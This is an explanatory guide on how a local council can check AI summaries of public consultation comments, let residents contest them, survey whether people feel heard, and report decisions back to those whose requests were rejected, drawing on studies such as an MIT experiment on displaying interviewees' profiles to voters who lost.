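A council can make a summary more precise by putting a number beside each claim, so that "some residents" becomes "30 of 1,000 comments". Readers can then see that a view exists and how common it is, and the writer can't make a view held by three people seem widespread. But the Department for Transport is wary of exact percentages. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the figures don't describe the public. The figures can also be wrong because of sorting errors. On one Scottish question, Consult put 318 responses under its most common theme and 277 under the next. After reviewers corrected the sorting, the counts were 250 and 329, which reversed the order. The council should give approximate counts and describe them as counts of comments.

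Reporting how many people made a comment is less useful when the comment is a factual claim, because one person is enough to point out a real problem. Readers could easily ignore "One resident said the barrier would block the way to the clinic" even if the claim is true.

This is a good reason to give rare views a separate section, as CAT does with its golden insights. The main difficulty is choosing what to include. In a consultation about booking driving tests, officials had an average of 64 golden insights per question, and some CAT users were unsure how these differed from main themes. A list that long may go unread. The town council could divide it into factual claims that would change the plan if true, for an engineer to check, and unpopular positions, for councillors to consider. It could leave comments that are merely unusual in the full record.

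Summarising groups separately can also make a rare view more prominent. CAT can look for themes separately among people who agree and disagree with a proposal, or among organisations and members of the public. If 250 of the 1,000 residents oppose closing the street all week, and all thirty market-day residents are among them, the thirty make up 12% of the opponents, compared with 3% of all residents. But they might disagree about the closure, and if they split evenly, they would make up 6% of the opponents and 2% of the supporters. The council should try more than one way of dividing residents, and shouldn't assume that a summary for traders represents every trader.

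### Links back to the comments

Reboot Democracy argues that people should be able to trace an AI summary back to the evidence behind it. Links work well for checking claims in the summary. A councillor who doubts that residents asked for a drop-off point can click through and read what they wrote. But links don't help readers find a view that the summary leaves out, because there is no claim to click on.

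Making the comments searchable partly solves the problem of summaries losing rare views. *Towards Effective EU E-Participation* (Sprenkamp, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes AskThePublic, a chatbot that answers questions about public feedback on European Commission proposals. It turns the user's question into an embedding, finds the comments with the most similar embeddings, and gives only those to an LLM to write an answer. The answer separates the views of different kinds of respondents and lists its sources.

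An engineer who asked such a tool about access to the clinic would probably find the paramedic's comment. A councillor who asked what residents thought of the whole scheme might not, because the LLM would receive only the comments whose embeddings were closest to that question. Search is therefore most useful to people who already suspect that something is missing.

### Testing coverage comment by comment

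The most direct safeguard is to check each comment against the summary. An LLM looks for a sentence in the summary that expresses the comment's main point and quotes it. If it can't find one, the comment goes on a list for a person to read, who can then decide whether to add the point. Residents could later look up their own comments and see any matching sentences.

This test would catch both the paramedic's comment and the thirty about market days if the LLM judged the matches correctly. But it might count "residents had different views on when to close the street" as a match for "close it on market days only". The instructions should therefore say that a comment matches only if the summary includes its specific request or fact, not just its topic. The council should also have someone check a sample of the LLM's matches, since a comment matched by mistake never reaches the list.

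It would save time if the LLM could flag uncertain matches. The Department for Transport's researchers tried something similar, using the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers when it sorted responses into themes. These probabilities were close to 100% every time, even when human reviewers thought the model was wrong. Comparing several runs is probably more useful, and the researchers suggest sending a response to a person when the runs give different answers.

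The council should look at the list of unmatched comments as well as the overall coverage percentage, because a summary that leaves out only the thirty market-day residents still has 97% coverage.

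## Checking the output with the people it speaks for

Software can match each comment to a sentence in the summary, but the person who wrote the comment is usually a better judge of whether the sentence means the same thing. Beth Noveck's 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, *Democracy's Compression Problem*, sets five standards for governments that use AI to listen to citizens: fidelity to what people said, preservation of disagreement, traceability to the evidence, contestability, and a clear connection to decisions. Contestability means that the people the output represents can dispute it. Traceability and contestability are most useful before the output reaches councillors, while mistakes are still easy to fix.

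### Correcting the analysis in the room

Dembrane, a Dutch platform, lets participants dispute its analysis before they go home. A phone on each table records the conversation, and the software transcribes it and drafts a summary of the main themes and disagreements. Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg used Dembrane in 2026 for a citizens' assembly on public spaces with about 40 randomly selected residents. According to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026), members and facilitators read the analysis together after each small-group discussion and corrected any misinterpretations.

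Checking the draft with participants catches errors while they still remember the conversation. If the draft lists closing the market street as a table's request, a resident can point out that they meant only on market days, and the others can confirm it. In Esch, where one facilitator followed the French-speaking groups through Dembrane's English version, checking could also catch errors before translation spread them. A transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, describes a similar practice in online rooms of ten, where people interrupt to correct mistakes they see in the live transcript or summary.

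Checking the output with participants takes meeting time and may come too late to give them a sense of ownership. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn against presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said". One facilitator told them that sorting ideas into themes is the heart of the process, and others had seen groups lose energy when AI did it. The paper, which one of Dembrane's founders co-wrote, recommends treating the AI's version as a first draft for the group to revise.

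A group can also approve a summary that leaves somebody out. Dembrane doesn't record who said what, which lets people speak more freely but prevents the platform from showing each person how it summarised them. Anyone who disagrees with the rest of the table has to ask for a correction in front of the others. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) describes a Ukrainian trial in which the organisers' prompts led Dembrane to favour majority opinions and omit minority ones. Most people at a table might find such a summary accurate. Bridge concluded that minority views need a separate instruction. A private way to send corrections after the meeting would help too.

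Tired participants may approve the analysis just to finish. To test for this, the council could plant a mistake in a practice summary and see how many tables notice. It should also have participants check the output again after each later step, because merging accurate table summaries can still lose views. At the Esch assembly, 91 guiding ideas became 30 drafting ideas before members wrote their recommendations. The organisers' *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) says that the facilitation team validated all AI-assisted outputs, but facilitators can't always know what a member meant.

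### Showing each person how the system read them

If residents contribute online, the council can show each of them a personal record of how their input was used. For a vote map, the record would show their opinion group and the votes that put them there. For a summary, it would show the themes the software assigned to their comment and the sentence meant to express it. A resident who wrote about market days would see if the software had filed the comment under "close the street".

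People can check a record only if they understand it. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes a system that selects arguments to show to voters. The system ranks each argument by adding three numbers: one for the argument itself, one for links from arguments that reinforce it, and one for links from arguments that rebut it. Participants can look up these numbers and see which arguments they would have received under different settings. The paper suggests that a sum of three terms is about as much as people can check while deciding how to vote. A position on a Polis map depends on votes on every statement, so the council would do better to list the five votes that most affected each person's position.

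To offer personal records, the council must link people to their comments, at least through a private code. Many people won't look at their records (few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had written), so the council shouldn't count silence as approval. It could instead show a random sample of residents three versions of their comment, including the software's, and ask which is closest to what they meant.

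Once people can object, somebody has to decide what an objection does. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contestability as a structured procedure for disputes, which expects conflict instead of trying to turn it into consensus. Zaghouani proposes such a procedure, though it is untested. Participants can flag a clause that misrepresents them, attach their original contribution and explain the problem in up to 100 words. Each person gets three challenges per round, and people in underrepresented clusters get more:

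challenges = 3 + 2 × (1 − p)

Here p is the cluster's share of participants. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people, so p is 0.06 and the formula gives each of them 4.88 challenges. Each person in a cluster of 120 would get 3.8 if the same formula applied. Members of the minority would therefore get about one more challenge each, but there are still only a tenth as many of them. Reviewing the challenges could also take a lot of time. If 200 people submitted three challenges each and each challenge took two minutes to review, five reviewers would need the full four hours that Zaghouani sets as a target.

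A veto rule might require support from, for example, 20% of active participants before the group reconsiders a clause. With 200 active participants, that is 40 people, so the 12 could not reach the threshold together. A threshold is reasonable when people dislike the group's position, because otherwise anyone could hold up the text, but it is a poor rule for misreporting. If a sentence attributes the wrong view to a resident, that resident's objection should be enough, provided the original comment supports it. Checking objections against the original comments also stops organised groups from using "corrections" to add new arguments.

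### Links that people actually open

Linking each claim in a summary to the comments behind it reveals claims that no participant made. The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* predicts that summaries will need better audit trails from themes back to people's exact words. But a linked comment may not support the claim, and a writer who wants to discredit a position can link to a comment from its angriest supporter.

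Readers may also take the links themselves as proof. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, studied 24 people using a tool that answers questions about bills on AI and cites the relevant passages. Participants took the citations as a sign that the answers were based on the text, but rarely checked it. Residents might be keener to check claims about their own words than these participants were to check unfamiliar legislation, but councillors reading other people's comments are more like the participants.

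Gaikwad and colleagues cite earlier research that found explanations reduce over-reliance on AI mainly when they make checking easier. The council could therefore print a short quotation beside each important claim instead of putting it behind a link. It should also pay someone to check a random sample of the links. If 5% of a large set of links are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one wrong link.

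### Voting on the final text

A ratification vote catches text that many participants reject, including wording that no longer matches what they agreed. In Esch, members heard each recommendation read aloud and could agree, signal a minor concern, or stand up to make a serious objection. The organisers counted the concerns and objections. Their rule was to withdraw a recommendation if more than 20% of the assembly, or more than eight of 40 members, seriously objected.

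This does little for small groups. If eight members who use wheelchairs all objected to a recommendation, it would still pass, although the record would show eight objections. The total used to calculate the threshold also matters. Anton and Thielen's list has 42 names and marks six as withdrawn, which leaves 36. Eight objectors would be 22% of 36, but they would fall short of a threshold based on 40.

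A vote can easily become a formality. Esch's members reviewed the city's feedback on 80 proposed actions, revised the wording and voted, all in one day. A sponsor that wants quick approval can present the text when everyone is tired and leave no time to reopen it. Standing up to object also takes some confidence, so a secret ballot would probably reveal more disagreement. Online, the main problem is turnout. If 200 of 1,000 participants vote and 180 approve, the council can advertise 90% approval even though only 18% of participants voted in favor.

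The ballot should ask separately whether people accept the text and whether it describes their position fairly. A resident who wants the closure only on market days could reject an all-week closure but confirm that the report explains the market-day option correctly. The council can also ask people who weren't in the room. According to the public-sector news site Wired-Gov, organisers in Camden, London, took ideas about adult social care from 41 randomly selected residents to the wider public before the group reached its conclusions. This can reveal objections that the smaller group missed, but it adds work, and people choose whether to respond.

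### Publishing a minority report

A minority report lets people who can't accept the main text set out their position and reasons in their own words, which even a fair vote doesn't record. The thirty market-day residents might need only half a page. The council would have to help them find each other, since people who commented separately online may not know that others agree.

A sponsor can use a minority report to set aside objections it doesn't want to answer. The Consultation Institute recommends addressing minority viewpoints instead of hiding them in an appendix. The drafters of the main text may also make less effort to accommodate people who will have their own report. An organised lobby could use a minority report to make its support look larger than it is. Limiting the report's length and printing the number of people who support it would reduce that last risk.

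The council can also publish the votes, so that readers can find disagreements that nobody wrote up. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* does this for a discussion about AI and religious or cultural traditions. Overall, 14 of 35 people agreed that AI talks about their faith or culture like an outsider, but 60% agreed in one opinion group and 15% in the other. The table marks a group's figure as thin data if it is based on fewer than five votes.

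### Three survey questions

None of these checks measures whether participants feel represented, so the council has to ask them. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg developed a survey scale for conversations. People rate eight statements, each beginning "In this conversation", from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree").

| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Feeling heard overall | I felt heard by the other(s) |
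| Voice | I could say what I really wanted to say |
| Attention | The other listened to what I said |
| Attention (reversed) | The other was more concerned with him/herself than with what I said |
| Empathy | The other tried to put him/herself in my shoes |
| Empathy (reversed) | The other was insensitive to my thoughts and feelings |
| Respect | The other treated me with respect |
| Common ground | We understood each other |

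The two reversed statements partly correct for people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 5 throughout scores 5 on six statements and 1 on the other two, for an average of 4. If the council has space for only one statement, Roos and colleagues recommend the first. It accounts for about half of the variation in the full scale, so the result is less precise than the full scale.

They found average scores of 3.92 among Dutch participants recalling their last online conversation and 3.51 among Americans recalling one in which they had wanted to make a point or get something done. A council's score of 3.5 therefore isn't necessarily good, even though it is above the midpoint of 3. Scores were lower when one side had more authority, as a council does. Scores also correlated at 0.75 with achieving one's goals in the conversation, so residents who expect to get what they want will probably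 report feeling more heard. The scale measures conversations with people, and Roos and colleagues say that feeling heard by an institution needs further research.

Being heard is also only one part of being represented. The council should ask three questions and report the answers separately:

- *Was I heard?* "I could say what I really wanted to say" works for an AI interview as it stands. "The council listened to what I said" is an adaptation that needs testing.
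- *Does this text reflect my view?* People can answer this only after reading the output. A follow-up question should ask what is missing.
- *Did it matter?* Before the decision, people can say only whether they expect their input to make a difference. The council should ask again afterwards, and even then the answers measure belief in influence, not influence itself.

After the interview about benches, the pensioner might answer 5, 1 and 2, giving the 1 after reading the summary. The baker, who felt ignored but whose line about deliveries appears in full, might answer 1, 5 and 2. Both sets of answers average 2.7, although the summary needs improving for the pensioner and the interview for the baker.

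High scores for feeling heard can't replace checking the text. In *Toward understanding understanding*, Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017) reviewed research on relationships and concluded that feeling understood is only modestly related to actually being understood.

### Whom to survey

Surveying only the people who stay to the end leaves out many of those with complaints. In the American part of Roos and colleagues' research, the less people felt heard, the more they intended to avoid talking with the same person again. Someone who felt ignored in a consultation may skip the last session and the survey. Others leave because of illness or work, so the council should ask everyone who left why they did.

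Suppose 300 of the town's 1,000 participants answer the survey and average 4.2. If the other 700 would have averaged 2.5, the true figure is

(300 × 4.2 + 700 × 2.5) / 1,000 ≈ 3.0

The council can't tell from the 300 answers whether this is true. It would learn more by phoning 50 randomly chosen people who didn't respond than by collecting another hundred replies from enthusiasts.

People who never took part can still say whether the output reflects their views. Esch invited 10,000 residents, and 551 registered. About 500 of these were willing to take part but did not become members, so they would make a useful comparison group. If they find their views in the recommendations much less often than members do, the difference may come from who got a seat or from what members learned together. The council should also ask some of those who ignored the invitation why they did, since distrust of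 AI would be a reason to change the process. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that even a perfect analysis can't make participants more typical of everyone the decision affects.

### When the average hides a group

Suppose 100 residents rate how well the summary reflects their view. Ninety give it an average of 4.2, and ten who need a drop-off point give it 2.2. The overall average is

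(90 × 4.2 + 10 × 2.2) / 100 = 4.0

The average score of 4.0 looks like a success, but it would stay the same if a revision raised the majority's score to 4.3 and lowered the minority's to 1.3. A designer who tries only to keep the average high therefore has little reason to protect the ten people in the minority.

The council should therefore report the score for each opinion group and show the lowest score as prominently as the average. It should choose the groups before looking at the scores, because with enough small groups, one will score badly by chance. If everyone's answers came from the same distribution, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of twenty groups of ten would average about 3.4. A score of 2.2 is too low to dismiss as chance.

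Opinion groups will still miss people the software has put in a larger group, and people like the paramedic, whose concern nobody else has. To include them, the council can also publish the share of all participants who answered 1 or 2, and their reasons. The council should combine or withhold results for groups so small that readers could identify their members.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

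People may give high scores to be polite, especially if the facilitator who spent the day with them collects the forms. An independent evaluator and anonymous answers reduce this pressure. Organisers' impressions can be encouraging, but they are even weaker evidence. For example, Apolitical reports that facilitators at Co-operation Ireland noticed "a lot more vulnerability than we've heard previously" after introducing Dembrane's tool.

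Residents can also enjoy a tool because it is new. If scores fall the second time they use it, novelty probably explains part of the first result. Asking the same people again after three months would show whether the feeling lasts, though by then they may also be reacting to the council's decision.

People may also approve a text because it is well written, which is harder to correct for. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build an AI tool for reflecting on one's own values, on the danger of "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), where a system writes a coherent position for someone and presents it as that person's own. In most rounds of the Habermas Machine study, participants said that the group statement expressed their view better than their own written opinion did. The statement may have represented their views accurately, or they may have adopted a view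 that was better written than theirs. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the machine's designers also treated agreement between participants as evidence that it had worked.

A council can use a decoy to test whether residents' ratings of a summary depend on what they wrote. An LLM writes a second summary without seeing any comments, and each resident rates one of the two, chosen at random. The council tells them about the decoy afterwards. If the real summary scores 4.0 and the decoy 3.9, the residents' comments account for little of the score. The council should also compare the two summaries within each opinion group, because the decoy is likely to score lower among people with less common views.

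## Reporting back to participants, including those who lost

If the council closes the market street without reporting back, most residents will learn the outcome from the road signs. They will know whether they got what they wanted, but not whether anybody considered what they wrote. *Voice to Vision* (2025) describes a data tool that researchers designed with planners and residents. One resident in the project asked to compare "what the community is saying" with "what is actually being done", and a planner said they had no systematic way to set out everything residents had told them, followed by the recommendations. If a council starts such a record only after the decision, probably nobody will remember which comments mattered.

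### What a report back can contain

The shortest report gives only the result, such as the date the street will close to cars. Adding the vote count shows people on the losing side how many others agreed with them. If residents and councillors both voted and the council publishes only the residents' vote, readers may think that residents made the decision when councillors did.

The council can also give its reasons, which a vote count doesn't show. Each resident has a personal record of how the software interpreted their comments, and the council can add what it did about each one. It can also tell residents when the decision takes effect, how to challenge it, and when the council will review it.

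A report can give the result and the vote accurately without showing the thirty market-day residents whether councillors discussed market days. Those residents could check the record of their own comments to see whether the output covered their view, but they could learn whether that view affected the decision only if the council gave its real reasons.

### Losers' consent

*Losers' consent* means that people accept a decision that went against them. *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, by Blais, Daoust and colleagues, takes the idea from research on elections, where losers have to overcome their resentment and be willing "to accept the outcome". People can accept a decision and still disagree with it and speak against it. One participant in an experiment described below said they had to "honor and respect" a decision they disliked, but could still protest and write letters.

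Between elections, people often have to keep living with a decision that hurt them. In *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It isn't over until it's over"), de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023) use school closures to study how the process after a decision affects its legitimacy. Parents who lose a school, like traders who lose their customers' parking, have strong reasons to keep fighting if they think the council never listened.

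People can lose votes in an assembly and still be satisfied with how it went. In June 2023, Blais and colleagues organised a weekend assembly of about 100 residents in Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal. Members heard from an expert, discussed four possible changes to local elections, and voted on each by secret ballot. Of the 101 who answered the final survey, 42 were never on the losing side, 38 lost once, 14 lost twice and seven lost three times. Only two people were dissatisfied with the assembly, and both had lost once. Among the losers of each vote, at least two-thirds were very satisfied.

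But the members had little to lose. The questions, such as whether to allow internet voting, were not especially contentious, and the organisers had told everyone that the assembly had no mandate. The members were volunteers who were more interested in politics than most people in Quebec. The survey measured their satisfaction with how the assembly was run, not whether they accepted its decisions.

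In a larger study, *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, Billen and Bernhard-Rump measured acceptance of the decision itself. They had 1,552 people in Germany take part in a ten-day online discussion of either euthanasia or alcohol sales and then vote. Winners accepted the decision more than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. An AI feature that suggested replies to opposing comments tended to make the discussion seem more diverse than most other versions of the platform did. The overall effects were modest. The researchers also couldn't assign people to perceive diversity, so people who were readier to accept losing may have remembered the discussion as more diverse.

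### The MIT experiment

*AI and Collective Decisions*, a study by researchers mostly at MIT, tested whether showing losers the people behind a decision would help them accept it. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through an online work platform, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, their jobs and three policy topics.

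In a second session, everyone voted on three proposals: to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to make companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones. About half the participants then saw a display of the people whom the AI had interviewed, each shown as a small figure. A figure's position from left to right showed how strongly an AI model thought that person would support the proposal, and its height showed how relevant their experiences were. Viewers had to open one profile each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear recordings of these people describing their lives. Those who had been interviewed also saw their own figure and could dispute its position. The model put people on the correct side of a proposal 82% of the time.

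All participants, with or without the display, then saw a page announcing that the decision had gone against their vote. This produced four groups of 42 to 48 people: interview and display, interview only, display only, and neither. The researchers estimated the effects with the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × interview + β₂ × display + β₃ × (interview × display) + controls

where "interview" and "display" are 1 for people who had them and 0 for everyone else. The last β matters because the display might work differently for people who have already given an interview. For trust in the outcome, β₂ is 0.71 and β₃ is −0.53. The display therefore raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people without an interview, but by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 among those with one. The table gives the same calculation for the other results.

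| Effect, in standard deviations | Display, without an interview | Display, with an interview | Interview, without the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (borderline) | 0.11 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (borderline) | 0.09 | 0.51 |

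The interview did more than the display to make people feel heard, but only the display clearly increased their trust in the outcome. The difference between the first two columns is statistically significant only for trust. The researchers suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested in the process and took losing harder, which would fit the frustration effect. One interviewee said that if a vote went their way "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it failed.

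The survey's measure of feeling heard combined three statements that did not fit together well, so the separate answers are more informative than the total. On scales that mostly had seven points, the interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points, while the display hardly changed it. The display had the clearer effect on agreement with "I felt that my input was valuable in this process", raising it by about one point among people without an interview. Neither the interview nor the display had a clear effect on whether people thought the proposals reflected their own opinions and experiences. That statement came closest to measuring whether the output represented them, but the researchers suspect they worded it badly.

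The display also increased respect for the other participants and the belief that they were being rational, each by 0.58 standard deviations. It didn't measurably change support for the proposals or make people keener to talk to one another. This suggests that losers can become more accepting without changing their minds.

However, the display was compared with a weak alternative. People with neither the interview nor the display voted and then learned that they had lost, and one of them called the experience "some bull". Almost any information might have improved on that. The experiment can't show whether the recordings, the life stories or simply the spread of opinion made the difference, and it had no group that received a clear written explanation instead. Testing such an explanation would be the most useful next step, because a council could produce one for far less money.

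### What participants still wanted to know

The researchers also interviewed 22 participants afterwards. Some who had given an interview and seen the display were troubled that they couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at their profile. One wanted a guarantee that every profile would reach a minimum number of voters. The designers could show people how often others had opened their profiles, but worry that this would encourage them to say provocative things for attention, as on social media. It would probably be safer to guarantee everyone a few listeners and tell them once those people have listened.

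Others wanted reasons. One asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another objected that the decision page showed only that a majority was in favour. "That's not a reason," said the participant, who wanted to know, for example, whether the proposal was good for business. People without the display were more suspicious. One said the process seemed "rigged", and others asked who had voted which way and how their own answers had affected the result.

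Several people wanted a chance to revise the proposals or vote again after hearing from others. A report that arrives after the decision is final can't give them that chance. The town council could publish its intended decision and reasons two weeks before the binding vote, so that the thirty market-day residents have time to point out mistakes in the reasoning.

### Winning acceptance for a fixed outcome

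The researchers in the MIT experiment arranged for every participant to lose, however they voted, which let them study losers' reactions under similar conditions. A display showing majority support for a proposal would have looked odd beside an announcement that it had failed, so the researchers chose which profiles to show.

They gave each profile a weight w, which set its chance of selection. They kept the weights as equal as possible while making the average support s reach a target:

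minimise (w₁ − 1/n)² + … + (wₙ − 1/n)²

subject to w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 and w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ = target

Suppose four residents' support for closing the market street is 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, which averages 50. To raise the average to 60, the method gives them weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Reversing the weights lowers the average to 40. The town will seem to favour the closure if the council draws a hundred profiles with the first set of weights, and to oppose it if the council uses the second set.

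The researchers aimed for an average of 75 when a proposal passed and 25 when it failed. They couldn't reach these targets with the interviews they had, but they always got the average above 50 when a proposal passed and below 50 when it failed.

| Proposal | Average support shown when it failed | Average support shown when it passed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 minimum wage | 41.1 | 63.3 |
| Strong priority for domestic applicants | 44.0 | 67.8 |
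| Race and gender in hiring | 31.8 | 54.7 |

The recordings came from real people, and the researchers didn't alter anyone's predicted support. They had considered doing so but thought participants would notice if a person's score didn't match what they said. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", then heard their own recording and decided that the profiles must be genuine. They were right about the profiles, but the percentages were still misleading.

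Among people without an interview, the display raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points and with "I understood how the proposal decisions were made" by 1.1 points. But the researchers had fixed the decisions in advance, and participants had no way to know this. A council that measured only whether participants felt they understood the decisions could mistake that feeling for transparency.

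A council could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had made before asking anyone. It could open with a cyclist, a parent and a café owner who all want the street closed, and opponents might feel that they had lost fairly to reasonable people. They would have had no influence, but they could not tell that from the display. An honest selection would be just as persuasive, so the trust the display produces does not show that the process deserved it.

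The council could show a biased selection of profiles even if each one is correct, so letting people check their own isn't enough. To prevent this, the council could publish the rule for choosing profiles before anyone votes, and show either everyone or a random sample. An outside body could hold the votes and calculate the totals. If the council also publishes the full list of positions without names, and gives each resident a private code for finding their own, anyone can compare the average on the list with the average on the display. Councillors' reasons also need to come from the meeting where they decided, rather than from software that selects the comments that best support the outcome.

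### Official replies and taking part again

Field studies of official replies rarely measure whether people accept a decision. They mostly measure whether people take part again, which is easier to observe. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, explain the connection with a simple model:

R = P × B − C

The reward people expect from taking part depends on the chance that it will make a difference, the benefit if it does, and the time and effort it takes. A report back mainly changes their estimate of that chance. It can discourage people by showing that their comments had no effect, and it can also raise their estimate too high if the council credits residents with something it would have done anyway.

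Sjoberg and colleagues tested the model on FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of problems such as potholes and broken streetlights to the local council. Users whose first problem was fixed within 35 days had an estimated 18.2% chance of sending another report within the year, compared with 11.6% for other users, so most didn't return even when the council had done what they asked. The researchers excluded people who returned to the site to mark their own problem as fixed, because they are more active to begin with, and counted only repairs that somebody else had recorded. The comparison is still observational. Keen residents are more likely to report again, and they might also write clearer reports that are easier to act on.

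An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, avoided this problem by assigning replies at random (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019, *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*). The researchers worked with the city authority to ask 2,866 residents to report on rubbish collection by text message over eight weeks. In some neighbourhoods, residents received two to five extra messages a week explaining that the waste department had their reports and was using them to draw up action plans. They also got a phone call halfway through, and the authority carried out the plans. Residents elsewhere got no replies, and the authority didn't see their reports until the eight weeks were over.

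The effect of replies depended on how long people had been involved. Among those recruited in a round about seven months earlier, the share who sent at least one usable report rose from 17.5% to 26.7%, and the number of reports per person rose by 79%. Among new recruits, the share rose from 34.4% to 38.8%, with no clear increase in the total number of reports. Buntaine and colleagues argue that people first act on their existing beliefs about the government, and that replies matter more as they learn whether it responds. Being nominated by a neighbour or local leader made no clear difference, nor did public recognition.

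Many councils publish "you said, we did" reports, which pair each request with an action. The Kampala messages did something similar, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the cleaner streets. Buntaine and colleagues deliberately combined the two because they expected that people would not believe messages without action, and would not connect action to their reports without messages. The result is good evidence for telling people about real improvements, but it doesn't show that messages alone would work.

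None of this covers people whose requests an authority turned down. The best evidence on them comes from companies that ask the public for ideas and reject nearly all of them. INSEAD Knowledge's *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say "No Thanks"* summarises research on more than 70,000 organisations, published as *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*. Of first-time contributors, 88% got no response. Those who received even a bare rejection were more likely to submit another idea than those who heard nothing, and including an explanation made it more likely still. Replies were most effective when they matched the contributor's writing style, for example by using formal language with someone who had written formally.

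How far the reply engaged with the idea made no difference to whether people came back. This is a problem for anyone who plans to judge replies by return rates. An LLM can quickly copy the style of ten thousand residents, and people might well return after a warm letter that doesn't explain why the council rejected their request. But a paramedic trying to keep a route to the clinic open has more at stake than someone offering a company an idea for a new product, and would probably notice an empty reply.

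### What to tell people whose input the council rejected

A "you said, we did" report can leave out everything the council refused to do. To include participants who lost, the council also needs to list the requests it rejected, as specifically as those it accepted. For the thirty residents who wanted the street closed only on market days, the council might record their request and explain that councillors considered it. They voted seven to four to close the street all week because the bus company could not run two routes. The council would also tell residents where to read the bus company's evidence, and promise to reopen the question in a year if traders' takings had fallen by more than a tenth. Residents might still be furious, but they could check the claim about the buses and would know what might change the decision.

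If a council rejects a request as "too expensive", participants can't check that reason unless the council also states the cost and how much it was willing to spend. The other information a reply needs depends on what happened to the request.

| What happened to the request | What the reply should include |
|---|---|
| Councillors considered it and preferred something else | Whose interests they put first, the evidence they used and how they voted |
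| The council had no power to grant it | Who does have the power, and whether the council said so before asking |
| The council adopted part of it | Which part it rejected, and why |
| The council was already going to do it | The fact that it was already in the plans |
| The summary left it out | An admission that councillors never saw it, and whether they will look at it now |

An LLM can help sort a thousand comments under these headings and draft the replies. It shouldn't supply the council's reasons, because it can easily write a sensible explanation that no councillor had in mind. The council can record its reasons when it votes, have the software attach the relevant one to each comment, and ask an official to check a sample. Residents also need a way to object when a reply answers something they didn't say.

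Who delivers the news may also matter. A research summary published by idw, a German science news service, describes three experiments on controversial proposals, such as a local ban on begging. Voters on the losing side were less critical of the process if their own political leaders had sent a "good loser" message. The head of the traders' association could therefore do more than the mayor to calm the traders. But the council should leave the association free to call the process unfair, because traders would have no reason to trust a forced endorsement.

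Gordon argues that people trust messengers rather than information, and that messengers earn trust by listening before they speak. Gordon's example is Evanston, Illinois, where health data from 2022 showed that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the data, the city invited residents to examine them, add what they knew and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were then willing to work with the city on the problem. This is only one account, and the exercise was of a different kind, but the town could similarly go through a draft of its report with people from both sides before releasing it.

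The hardest reply to write may be the one to a participant whose request was left out of the summary councillors read, such as a pensioner who asked for a bench. An honest reply would say that councillors didn't see the request, apologise, and give the date when they will discuss it. A polite letter thanking the pensioner for a valuable contribution would probably be welcome, but it wouldn't disclose that the request was left out.

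## Tracing whether the input changed a decision

A council can report honestly and still be wrong about what residents changed. Officials who have read two hundred requests for benches may believe residents gave them the idea, even if benches were already in last year's draft budget. Checking this mostly means comparing dated documents, so somebody has to start keeping them before the first comment arrives.

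### A procedure in four steps

1. Record what the sponsor plans to do, what it has ruled out and what it hasn't decided.
2. List what the input asked for.
3. Match each request to the decision.
4. Ask what the sponsor would have done without the input.

The town council could do the first step in an afternoon by writing down its intentions for each part of the market street and giving a dated copy to an outside body. If it didn't, a researcher can recover some of those intentions later, and Vrydagh suggests looking in party manifestos, policy agendas and media interviews. These sources are more useful for politicians than for officials, whose preferences are seldom public, so a researcher may need to interview officials before the exercise begins.

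The list of requests should come from the comments and votes as well as the summary, because otherwise the test misses any request that the software left out of the summary. Each entry should include how many people supported the request and which opinion groups they belonged to, so that the council can later check whether it granted minority requests less often. Entries also have to be specific, because almost any decision matches a vague request such as "improve access".

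A decision can match a request only in part, so a yes or no is not enough. Vrydagh separates a policy's goals from the means of reaching them, and broad principles from practical arrangements. A council that responds to the request for a drop-off point by promising "a street for everyone" has adopted the goal but not the means, which is a partial match at best. The result also depends on when somebody checks. The drop-off point might be in the draft scheme but not the approved one, or the council might approve it but never build it.

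Comparing the decision with the earlier plans then shows what kind of influence residents may have had. Vrydagh distinguishes five kinds, illustrated here with the market street.

| Kind of influence | What the council had planned | What it decided after hearing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Close the street | Close the street, as residents also asked |
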